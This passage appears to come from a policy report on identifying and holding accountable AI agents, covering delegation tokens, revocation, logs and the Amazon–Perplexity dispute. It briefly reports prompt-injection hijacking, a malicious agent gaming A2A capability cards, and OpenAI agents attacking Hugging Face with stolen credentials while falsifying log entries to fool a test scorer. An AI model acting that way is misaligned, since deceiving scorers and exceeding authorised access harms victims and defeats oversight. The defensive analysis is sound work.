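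3. It checks the traveller's signature, and uses the identity provider's public key to confirm who the traveller is.
4. It compares the tokens line by line. The sub-agent's actions, fare, airlines and expiry time must all fall within the flight agent's limits, and the traveller must have allowed a further level.
5. It checks that neither token has expired and that nobody has revoked either of them.
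6. It confirms that holding a $240 seat falls within the sub-agent's limits.

If the sub-agent asked for a $280 seat, step 6 would fail even though the traveller allowed $300. If a hijacked flight agent had issued a token for fares up to $500, step 4 would fail.

In general, if P₁ is the set of actions the traveller allows, and P₂ to Pₙ are the sets allowed at each later link, the last agent may take only the actions in

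P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Every link in the chain has to allow an action, so adding a link can never enlarge the set of permitted actions. The whole permission ends at the earliest expiry time in the chain.

This rule limits what each sub-agent can do, but not what they can do together. If the flight agent creates twenty sub-agents and each holds one seat, all twenty chains are valid and the traveller has twenty seats on hold. To prevent this, the traveller's token would need to limit the total number of seats, and the airlines would need a shared count of the seats already held. A shared spending cap also needs a common record of what has been spent.

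Chains between companies are harder still because their agents may describe permissions differently. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with exactly how it interprets the request. A hotel agent might answer, "one room, Friday night, at most $150, no access to payment details". The traveller or the flight agent would approve this before any work began, and both sides would keep a record. The exchange could reveal a misunderstanding early, but a hijacked flight agent will approve the wrong thing if the traveller isn't asked.

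Web Bot Auth does not provide such a chain. A request can carry several signatures, for example one from the agent and one from a company that runs its browser on a remote machine. The browser company can also include the agent's signature in what it signs, which records that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed. Meunier and Major note that this does not show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026), a related draft, may help connect the two kinds of proof. It includes a delegation token among four ways of giving a website the key it needs to check a signature.

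### Taking a permission back

Suppose the traveller changes plans at 2:10 p.m. and revokes the flight agent's permission. The identity provider marks the token as revoked at the address given in the token. Whether the token still works depends on how often the airline checks that address. If it checks before every request, the sub-agent's attempt at 2:30 fails. If it checks once an hour and last did so at 2:00, the attempt succeeds. If it never checks, the flight agent can keep buying tickets until midnight.

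Frequent checks make every booking depend on the identity provider's server. If that server goes down, the airline must either turn customers away or accept permissions that may have been withdrawn. Short-lived tokens reduce the need for checks. A token that lasts ten minutes leaves little time for misuse after revocation, but the agent needs a steady supply of new ones, so the issuer has to be available. The airline could accept a recent token for flight searches and check the revocation address only before a purchase.

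Revoking one link should also cancel everything below it. When the traveller withdraws the flight agent's permission, the sub-agent's token still has a valid signature and doesn't expire until 3 p.m. The airline will reject that token only if it also checks the traveller's. The flight agent can revoke one sub-agent's permission without affecting its own or that of other sub-agents. If the airline has already given the sub-agent a session cookie, it has to cancel that too, or the revocation will have no effect.

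Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a signing key. If a key is stolen, the provider can only remove it from its list of keys and wait for websites to fetch the new version. In the draft's example, sites may keep a copy for 24 hours. If the provider removes the key at noon, a site that fetched the list at 11:59 a.m. could accept the thief's requests until 11:59 the next morning. Short signature lifetimes limit how long a copied signature can be used, but a thief with the key can keep making new ones.

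The draft also tells sites to keep their saved keys when a list is unreachable, so that an outage at the provider doesn't cut off all of its agents at once. This seems right for reading web pages, but for payments a site might reasonably insist on a list that is only a few minutes old.

### Whom the airline has to trust

Each of these checks ends with a key that the airline has decided to trust. There are three main ways to establish that trust, and each has a weak point:

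| Source of trust | What the airline relies on | Single point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider | The provider's list of keys and its account records | The provider's signing key |
| Decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials | A credential signed by an issuer | The issuer |
| Hardware-anchored registry | A key held inside a chip, and the registry's entry for it | The chip maker's certifying key |

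The simplest option is for the provider to vouch for its own agents. It already knows which customer started each agent and can sign requests without asking the customer to do anything. South and colleagues encourage AI companies to act as identity providers, partly because current practices, such as putting the user's details in the user-agent label, are insecure. But someone who steals the provider's signing key can impersonate any agent that uses it. The provider also has a commercial interest in describing its agents favourably, and an outage can make all of them unverifiable at about the same time.

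A decentralised identifier (DID) is one that its owner creates without asking a central authority. In the design by Xu and colleagues, the owner publishes the agent's identity record, including its public key, on a blockchain, where anyone can look it up. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the identifier's holder, such as "this agent may book travel for employees of this company". The agent signs the credential again each time it uses it, so a copy is useless without the agent's key.

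This arrangement lets an agent keep its identity when it moves between platforms and show the airline only the facts the airline needs. No single company has to handle every login. But anyone can create as many DIDs as they like, so a DID without credentials shows only that the airline is dealing with the same key as before. Any further assurance depends on the credentials' issuer, and a careless or corrupt issuer defeats the system without breaking any cryptography. South and colleagues also say that verifiable credentials need more work to match OpenID Connect's tested methods for renewing and revoking tokens.

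Hardware can protect the private key. Many computers contain a security chip that creates a key and signs with it but never releases it, and the chip's maker certifies that the chip is genuine. A 2026 Internet-Draft on agent identity registries, a working document not necessarily endorsed by the IETF, proposes tying identities to hardware. With such a registry, copying an agent's files to another machine would not copy its identity. If the registry allowed only one identity per chip, a fraudster would also have to buy a chip for each identity.

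However, a chip identifies a machine, and one machine may run thousands of agents for different people. Software on that machine has to control which agents can use the chip's key, and an attacker who took over that software could obtain signatures without extracting the key. If the chip maker's certifying key leaked, imitation chips could pass the registry's checks as real ones. The registry's operator could also add false entries or remove genuine ones.

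Some registries make agents easier to find without providing evidence that they behave well. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes one such registry and describes a standard card of information about a signing agent. According to Meunier and Major, the registry lists the addresses of key lists, and websites still fetch the keys themselves.

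An airline could ask for evidence from two sources, such as the provider's signature and a credential from the traveller's employer. An attacker would then have to compromise both, provided the sources are separate. If the provider also issues the credential and keeps both keys on the same server, an attacker who breaks into that server can forge both pieces of evidence.

### What a valid signature cannot show

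Suppose the airline receives a booking with a valid signature and a valid delegation token. The flight agent may have made the booking as the traveller wished. But the provider might have replaced the agent's model that morning, a web page might have hijacked the agent, or a thief might have signed the request with a stolen key. The airline could receive exactly the same message in all four cases. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature does not show "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized".

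Delegation tokens fill only part of this gap. They show what the traveller permitted, but a hijacked agent can use a genuine permission to do something the traveller would have refused. The best defence is a narrow permission, so that planted text can make the agent choose badly among a few flights but not cancel the return ticket.

An agent with a valid signature can also misdescribe itself. Xu and colleagues cite the security company Trustwave's analysis of A2A, a protocol agents use to find and hire one another. Agents advertise their abilities on cards, and Trustwave showed that a malicious agent could use its card to attract most of the work. The agent didn't have to impersonate anyone, so checking its identity would not have exposed it.

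The proposed repairs cost very different amounts:

| Problem | Proposed repair | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced model or false claims about abilities | Tests of the agent by an issuer and at the time of use, as in AgentDID | About 13.5 seconds for a full check | The model check happens only once |
| Hijacked agent | Narrow permissions, and confinement that outsiders can verify, as in Airlock | About 7% more time per task with Airlock | Harmful actions within the permitted limits |
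| Stolen key | A key that never leaves a chip or a separate signing service | Depends on the system | An attacker who can still request signatures |
| Copied request | A nonce, and a signature over the whole request | A shared record of recent nonces | Sites that don't check the nonce |

Signatures add little overhead. The type used in Visa's protocol is 64 bytes long, and an ordinary processor can check one in well under a millisecond. Meunier and Major expect the noticeable delay to come from fetching a key list that the site hasn't saved yet. So there is little reason to leave signatures out because they can't detect hijacking.

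The most useful defence against key theft is probably to keep the key outside the agent's sandbox, as a credential broker does with passwords. A separate signing service could hold the key and record every signature.

That record could also help detect theft of the key. South and colleagues allow a delegation token to include an address where the airline can log the agent's actions. If the airline logs a booking that the signing service has no record of, somebody else has probably used the key. The provider would have to compare the two records often, because a thief can keep using the key until the provider removes it and websites notice the change.

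## From an identifier to a responsible party

Comparing two logs can expose a stolen key, but it doesn't recover any money. Suppose the agent that booked and cancelled a seat forty times in an hour cost the airline $4,000 in lost sales. To recover the money, or at least prevent a repeat, the airline has to use the agent's ID to find someone responsible for the agent.

The case for agent IDs as a source of accountability rests on four premises:

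1. Harmful actions carry a valid ID.
2. The ID leads to a legal person (a human or an organisation) whom others can reach.
3. The record of what the agent did is intact.
4. Someone has the power and the incentive to act on it.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, define accountability as a reliable path from an agent's action to a definite legal person, open only through due legal process. The path has two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to its principal. They argue that monitoring, reputation and sandboxes all help but give a harmed party no legal remedy, because a victim who can observe everything an anonymous agent does still has nobody to sue. They have a stake in this argument, since they and their institutions built China's national identity system for agents. It still seems right about compensation, but a business such as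 an airline can block an agent without going to court.

### How the shares multiply

Each premise will hold only some of the time. Suppose 80% of harmful actions carry an ID, 90% of those IDs lead to a reachable person, and 95% of the records in those cases survive. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. Out of 1,000 harmful actions:

| Condition | Share that meets it | Actions left |
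|---|---|---|
| The action carries a valid ID | 80% | 800 |
| The ID leads to a reachable person | 90% | 720 |
| The record survives | 95% | 684 |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684, so investigators could trace about 68% of the actions even though no single share is below 80%. If somebody then acts on half of the traced cases, only 342 of the original 1,000 actions have any consequence. Raising the lowest share, the proportion with IDs, from 80% to 90% would add about 86 traceable cases, while perfect records would add only 36.

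The calculation also counts every harmful action equally. Suppose 900 of them are mistakes that cost $100 each and 100 are frauds that cost $10,000 each. If 780 of the mistakes and 20 of the frauds carry an ID, IDs cover 80% of the actions but only about a quarter of the money lost.

### Actions with no ID, or with somebody else's

People planning fraud will leave the ID off their agents if they can. Even honest principals have some reason to do so. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who makes or uses an agent risks liability and so would rather its actions were hard to trace.

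The best reply is that the airline could let anyone search for fares but require an ID to hold a seat. Chan and colleagues note that this is harder for a service that also deals with ordinary software, which has no agent ID. IDs will therefore probably work best for mistakes and hijackings, where the principal isn't trying to hide, but that would still be useful. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. The company can see the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it.

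Stolen credentials are a harder problem, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model. The company had a good record of what happened, with more than 17,000 logged events, and had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection:

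| Date in July 2026 | Step towards attribution |
|---|---|
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, with no sign yet of a link |
| 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them |
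| 21 | OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role |

Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. These matches connected the two investigations. On July 17, the companies had been in contact about the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. As Chocron and colleagues point out, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

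Agent IDs might not have helped much. The agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, so tracing those credentials would have led to people who had, at most, left them exposed. The agents also had no reason to add IDs of their own. Hugging Face could have required a signed agent ID for every automated upload, but that would have shut out a lot of ordinary software. Credentials that work only with a key on the user's own machine would have been a better defence, because a copied credential would be useless without that key.

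OpenAI's network could instead have labelled all its outgoing traffic, whether or not the agents cooperated. This might have saved Hugging Face several days, but some of the traffic passed through other companies' systems, where the label could have been lost.

IDs would have been more useful inside OpenAI, where many test runs shared one credential for the package service, so the credential alone could not show which agent had done what. Chan and colleagues make a similar criticism of user accounts, which distinguish between users but not between one user's agents. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new runs in early July, before the attack.

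Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that carries no ID. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. It then asks the company that hosts the model to search its logs for that text within a short period. A match identifies the session and the account. In their tests, the method was nearly perfect when the agent's operator wasn't trying to avoid detection. Some operators filter or rewrite what the agent reads, so Chocron and colleagues also build the distinctive text into content that the agent needs for its task.

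This method covers some cases that IDs miss, but the agent must still be active, and somebody has to guess which company hosts its model or ask several companies. It doesn't work for people who run a model on their own machines.

### When the ID leads to the wrong person

A valid ID may lead to someone who isn't responsible, whom He and colleagues call a straw principal. A fraudster might pay a student $50 to pass the identity check and then register agents in the student's name, or might use a stolen identity. The trace would correctly reach the student, who may know almost nothing about the fraud. Every system that requires people to register under their real names has produced a market in verified accounts, and He and colleagues expect the same for agents. Their system checks identity once per person, so one straw principal can register any number of agents.

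Finding the right person may not be enough either. Arbel and colleagues observe that principals may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Agent identities don't yet carry over between countries, so an airline in Boston might be unable to use the identity of an agent registered in China.

Tracing an agent to a straw principal is still somewhat useful. Investigators can ask who paid the student, and a registry can cut off every agent in the student's name. A deposit or insurance policy arranged before the agent starts work can compensate the victim even if nobody finds the fraudster.

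When the principal is an organisation, a common difficulty is that nobody inside it accepts responsibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions. Victims then don't have to find the one decision that caused the harm. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for every AI identity to have a named human owner who is genuinely accountable. A manager who can't switch the agent off or see its log would not meet that requirement.

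### What an action log needs

An ID and a named owner don't establish what the agent did. For that, investigators need a log with an entry for each significant action:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | flightbot-3:82f6 | Which copy acted |
| Principal | A reference to the traveller's account | Whom the agent acted for |
| Permission | Token allowing one purchase of up to $300 | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
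| Action | Bought one seat to Chicago for $280 | What to undo or pay for |
| Time | Tuesday, 2:31 p.m. | The order of events, and which entries in other logs match |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the outcome, which separates attempts from completed actions, and a link to the task the request came from. But its sample format has no field for the principal, so an investigator would have to trace those links back to find the principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes also recording messages passed between agents and their intermediate results. These records help when the harm started several steps earlier, for example with text planted on a fare-comparison site.

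A log can't usefully record every action. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could link individual mouse clicks to agents, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. For a flight booking, one entry for each search, hold and purchase is probably enough.

The log also has to be kept where the agent can't change it. In the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool their test's scorer, not human investigators, but false entries can mislead investigators too. Agents could also edit logs inside their own sandboxes, but this didn't affect the authoritative record, which OpenAI kept elsewhere.

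### How chained hashes reveal a change

A company that runs a log may want to change it, for instance to hide a mistake by its own agent. Chained hashes make such changes easier to detect. Each entry's hash, or fingerprint, is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash.

A toy version is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose each entry is just the amount the agent spent. To get its fingerprint, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the amount, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from zero. The right-hand column shows what happens if somebody later changes the first payment from $280 to $180:

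| Payment | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| $280, changed to $180 | 86 | 83 |
| $45 | 65 | 44 |
| $120 | 90 | 40 |

An auditor who had written down the final fingerprint, 90, would get 40 when recomputing the chain and know that something had changed. Real systems use hash functions that make it infeasible to find a different set of entries with the same fingerprint.

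Without the auditor's copy, the company could change an entry, recompute every later fingerprint and present a consistent chain. It could also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still looked valid. Companies can prevent this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, or by using an external ledger as Airlock does.

A chain can show that an entry was changed, but not whether the entry was true. If an agent feeds false information to the logging software, the chain will preserve it. The best check is a second record from a party the agent doesn't control. The airline records what it sold, the bank records what it paid, and the proxy records which sites the agent contacted. If the agent's log contains one booking and the airline's contains forty, somebody should investigate the mismatch.

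### Who would act on a trace

The party with the best evidence may prefer not to disclose it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that put more than 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or threaten over $1 billion of damage to property. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the final version, weakened after lobbying, did not.

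Victims may not pursue a case either. A $280 ticket isn't worth a lawsuit, and an airline may prefer to absorb small losses. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods can solve individual cases, but each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

A model company that knows which account is behind an agent can respond without a lawsuit by warning the user, slowing the agent down or suspending it. A provider also has a reason to deal with repeated small complaints if airlines might otherwise block all its agents. Providers may still hesitate to report incidents that make them look bad. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to help companies learn from one another's failures, but expect that holding anyone accountable will require some government intervention.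 Lowering the reporting thresholds would be a sensible start, since the attack on Hugging Face was serious but fell far below the current ones.

### What can follow from attribution

Once somebody has traced an agent, there are several possible consequences:

| Consequence | Who can impose it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The airline | The principal can return with a new agent |
| Loss of reputation | Other businesses that share incident records | False reports, and newcomers with clean records |
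| Revocation of credentials | The issuer or a registry | Websites have to check for it |
| Rollback: undoing the action | The airline or the bank | Some actions are irreversible |
| Liability | A court | Delay, cost, and whether the principal can pay |

Blocking is the quickest, but only the last two can fully remedy the victim's loss. Rollback works for a mistaken booking, though it couldn't undo the theft of Hugging Face's private code because nobody could be sure that every copy was gone.

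Easy rollbacks can also make people careless. Chan and colleagues warn that if someone else bears the cost of undoing an agent's mistakes, users have less reason to supervise it and developers have less reason to build good controls. They suggest insurance with premiums or deductibles. For example, a traveller who had to pay the first $50 of every reversed booking would have more reason to check the date.

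Tracing an attack to a company doesn't by itself establish that the company is liable. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear, because the crime is knowingly breaking into a system and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A civil negligence claim doesn't require intent, but the victim would have to show that the company had been careless, and logs and earlier warnings would be important evidence.

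A signed permission makes it hard for an owner to deny having authorised the agent. Such denials are one of the threats Ramil and colleagues set out to address. The permission doesn't settle who should pay if the agent misused it. The traveller, the agent's provider and the model's developer might each have been able to prevent a bad booking, and an ID that names only the traveller could make the traveller easy to blame.

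Sometimes an AI agent causes harm even though nobody was careless. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a shop employee who commits a murder. The employer should be liable if it ordered or encouraged the crime, or could easily have prevented it. Otherwise the law relies on punishing the employee, but an AI agent has no property to lose and can't go to prison. In their proposal for companies run by AI systems, the company would hold assets that a court could take. A victim could then collect from the company, whether or not the threat of losing those assets changed how the agents behaved.

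Attribution can also lead to a negotiation, which requires knowing whom to ask. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them.

### Making a new identity cost something

Blocking and loss of reputation don't deter someone who can easily return under a new identity. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new copy of an AI model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. Ramil and colleagues likewise assume that attackers can register valid identities at negligible cost.

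Suppose a fraudster makes $20 with each agent before the airline blocks it, and a new ID costs $1. The profit is $19 per agent, or $19,000 for a thousand agents, even if the airline eventually blocks every one. A deposit changes the calculation. If g is the gain from one fraud, c the cost of a new ID, D the deposit, and p the chance of losing it, the fraud pays only when

g > c + pD

If the chance of losing the deposit is 50%, the deposit must exceed $38 to make the fraud unprofitable. If the chance is 20%, it must exceed $95. Better tracing raises this chance, so it allows smaller deposits. An airline could claim a deposit tied to an agent's ID without knowing the principal's name.

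Ramil and colleagues also propose tying collateral to an agent's actions, but honest people would have to put up the money too. A provider that runs a thousand short-lived agents would have to lock up $38,000 if each needed a $38 deposit. One deposit for all of a principal's agents would be more practical, provided it was large enough to cover the damage they could do together.

Requiring a verified person behind each ID also raises the cost of a new identity, but not by much if one person can register many agents. If a fraudster pays $50 for a straw principal who can register a thousand agents, each identity costs five cents. Applying sanctions to everything registered under the same person helps. But in China's system, websites see only the agent's identifier, so they can't ban the principal, who can register another. In a partial solution that He and colleagues describe, the registry cuts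 off a person's agents without revealing who the person is.

Websites can also give new agents less freedom. An airline might let a new agent hold one seat at a time and allow more after a few months without trouble. A blocked fraudster would then need a new ID and another few months of good behavior to regain the higher limit. Honest newcomers would face the same restrictions. A patient fraudster could still behave well until the limit was high enough to be worth abusing, or buy an ID with a good history. To guard against such fraud, the airline could keep the limit below what the principal's deposit or insurance would cover, however good the agent's record.

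## Privacy, gatekeeping and adoption

An airline can judge an agent by its record only if somebody has linked the agent's past actions. If the agent's ID can also be traced to a person, the same links show what that person has been doing. Critics of agent IDs ask who would hold this information and who would decide which agents can get an ID.

### The surveillance objection

Besides booking flights, the traveller's agent might in one week refill a prescription, look for a divorce lawyer, donate to a political party and reserve a table for two. If the traveller did these things without an agent, the pharmacy, law firm, party and restaurant would each know only about their own transaction. If the agent shows all four the same ID, any two of them can match their records, and the ID's issuer can link the matched records to the traveller's name.

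The issuer may be able to track the agent without the businesses' help. When the pharmacy asks the issuer whether the agent's permission is still valid, the issuer learns which business the agent is dealing with, and when. Checking before every request is the surest way to catch a revoked permission, but it also gives the issuer the most complete log of these dealings.

*Critique and Extension of the "IDs for AI Systems" proposal*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that an issuer could vouch for an agent's safety only if it knew the agent's model, knowledge and task, and therefore the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Companies and governments already hold much of this information, but an ID provider would have it all in one place and could analyse it instantly. The essay predicts that governments will want to be that provider. By its figures, which it says vary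 between institutes, 93% of people live outside liberal democracies and 53% live under authoritarian regimes, so oversight by courts and civil organisations would protect only the remaining 7%.

The objection applies even if the government that starts the system is trustworthy, because a later government could inherit a registry built to trace fraud, and a thief could copy its database. People who avoid agents might also be affected. A website that demands IDs from agents has to distinguish unlabelled agents from people, and it could do that by asking everybody for proof. Hadfield and colleagues, who support agent IDs, acknowledge that identity systems can create friction for people who have to show that they aren't agents.

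The objection about the issuer's log is the hardest to answer, because even the simplest ID can produce such a log. The objection about inspecting an agent's knowledge and task applies more to safety certificates than to IDs, since an issuer can identify an agent without reading its conversations.

Under the essay's proposal, only agents that belong to businesses and governments would need full IDs. A personal agent would show a user ID and perhaps the model's version, and a court order could reveal the rest. A fraudster could abuse this exemption by calling any agent personal. But a user ID that only a court can trace is close to what some supporters of agent IDs now propose.

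### A different ID for every website

Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from a workshop in August 2026 that uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. The agent registers with a third party, which links it to its principal, and each business then sees a different ID for the same agent. One common way to create such IDs is

ID = H(k, site)

where H is a hash function and k is a secret that the registry keeps for that agent. The flight agent might be a19c at the airline and 7e02 at the hotel. The airline sees a19c on every visit, so it can keep a record of the agent or block it. Without k, the airline and the hotel can't tell from the IDs that they are dealing with the same agent. A neutral third party could hold the principal's name in escrow and disclose it only if the agent caused harm and the request followed due process.

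The pseudonym hides nothing from an airline, which needs the passenger's legal name for the ticket. The design helps more with tasks that need no name, such as reading medical advice, but other details can still single somebody out. Suppose a site has a million visitors. One in 50 shares the traveller's city, one in 100 the travel date, one in 20 the language settings and one in 10 the agent product. If these details are independent, only about one visitor will match all four, because 50 × 100 × 20 × 10 is a million.

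| Who might follow the traveller | What separate IDs hide | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| An airline and a hotel that compare records | The link between the two IDs | Matching names, payment details and booking times |
| The registry | Nothing | Every ID it gave the agent, and perhaps every check |
| The agent's provider | Nothing | The whole conversation |
| A government | The name, until it gets the escrow opened | Whatever the registry and the escrow holder have kept |

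The airline could limit what the registry learns by downloading the full list of revoked permissions every few minutes and searching it privately, instead of asking about one agent at a time. The registry would then know only that the airline had fetched the list. Two independent bodies could also each hold part of the escrow, so that neither could open it alone.

These measures don't help much where a government can secretly order both bodies to cooperate. There, an escrow could be worse than no system, because it ensures there is a record for the government to demand. What the provider can see is a separate problem that exists even without agent IDs.

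### Proving that a person exists

A personhood credential avoids naming anyone. It proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one:

1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. It issues a signed credential, which stays on the person's device.
3. When a website asks, the device proves that it holds a valid credential but doesn't show which. It also produces a pseudonym that stays the same at that site and differs elsewhere.

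The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. If the traveller's agents could present such proofs, the airline could limit each person to holding two seats at a time, however many agents that person ran. The pseudonym would also let a website recognise a blocked person's next agent, which China's identity system for agents does not allow.

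The price is accountability, because a harmed business would have nobody to sue:

| Design | What the airline learns | Can it ban the person? | Can a victim find the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public ID linked to a name | The name | Yes | Yes |
| A different ID for each agent and site, with escrow | That a registered principal exists | Only with the registry's help | Yes, through the escrow |
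| Personhood credential | That a real person exists | Yes, at this airline | No |

People can also rent out their credentials, but fraud would still become more expensive. One straw principal could supply a thousand identities for $50. If the airline accepted only one identity per person, a fraudster would have to pay a thousand people, for a total of $50,000. To enforce that limit, the issuer must detect people who apply twice, which usually means keeping some record of their documents or biometrics.

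On October 18, 2026, World, an iris-scanning project of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, announced a version of its World ID for agents. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026), it is meant to help businesses determine whether an agent represents a real person. That would help against one operator whose thousand agents pose as a thousand customers. But a business that knows the person exists still doesn't know whether they approved the purchase. Iris scans also create a privacy risk, because someone whose scan is stolen can't change their iris the way they could change a password.

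Proof, an identity company in Boston, has taken the opposite approach. According to Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, its x401 protocol lets a website demand an identity checked against a government document and a biometric signature. An airline in a dispute would find this more useful than proof that some person exists, but the traveller would give up much more privacy.

### Who decides which agents can work

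Visa vets shopping agents before they receive a key, and Cloudflare plans to let registered agents past a site's other defences. Unapproved agents could still exist, but more and more businesses might turn them away. A few card networks, infrastructure companies and large platforms would then decide which agents were worth using.

This would burden small developers most because much of the cost of approval is fixed. If five gatekeepers each required a $20,000 review, the total of $100,000 would come to one cent per user for an agent with ten million users and $100 per user for an agent with a thousand.

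Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but a traveller who runs one at home has no provider to vouch for it. Even if the traveller published a signing key, the airline would have no reason to trust it.

Chan raises the related problem of neutrality. A business could give preferred agents a faster interface or secretly exempt them from its bot defences. This could distort competition, especially if the business also makes agents. Companies might also issue certificates that work only on their own platforms, so a user who switched platforms would lose their agent's good record. Chan had seen no evidence of either problem and recommended watching for them.

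Someone has to keep fraudulent agents out of payment networks, and card networks have the experience and a reason to do it. But identifying an agent can be separate from approving it. Under Web Bot Auth, any provider can publish its keys without asking permission, and each website decides how to treat the agents they identify. The risk of gatekeeping grows when many websites leave that decision to the same few companies.

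### Amazon against Perplexity

The clearest test of these arguments so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional agent that can shop for the user. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that about a year earlier, Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using agents in Amazon's store. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

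| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon sued Perplexity |
| March 9, 2026 | A district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems |
| March 17 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold before it took effect |
| August 4 | The Ninth Circuit threw out the order |
| September 10 | The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place after Amazon asked the full court to reconsider |
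| September 20–21 | Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's agent, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity |

Amazon's central complaint is about identification. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's agent. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity disguised the agent as a human user. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and said they should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

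Perplexity holds that an agent has the same permissions as its user, and compares the agent to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity accuses Amazon of trying to stifle competition so that it can promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. SiliconANGLE suggests that tens of billions of dollars in advertising could be at stake, because targeted advertisements don't influence an agent as they do a person. Amazon also competes directly with the agents it blocks. It put an AI shopping assistant in its search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

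It is reasonable for Amazon to worry about an unlabelled program in a customer's account, particularly one that sends screenshots to another company. Amazon's commercial interest doesn't show that its security concerns are a pretext, but it is setting the rules for its own competitors, as the gatekeeping objection predicts.

The appeals court's ruling depended on how Comet works. The agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court found that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation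 could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

Civil-liberties groups welcomed the ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, had filed a brief in support of Perplexity, joined by Mozilla and the open AI research group EleutherAI. In its response, the foundation wrote that large companies too often use the anti-hacking law to "bully upstarts and innovators".

The ruling is narrow, however. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Courts might treat an agent differently if it contacts Amazon directly from its provider's servers. This gives developers a legal reason to put agents in the user's own browser, where isolation is weakest because the browser is often already logged in to the user's accounts.

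Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, as LinkedIn did against hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ won on the anti-hacking law at the same appeals court, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon has now turned to contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. In late September, the case was back at the district court without a final decision. Meanwhile, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

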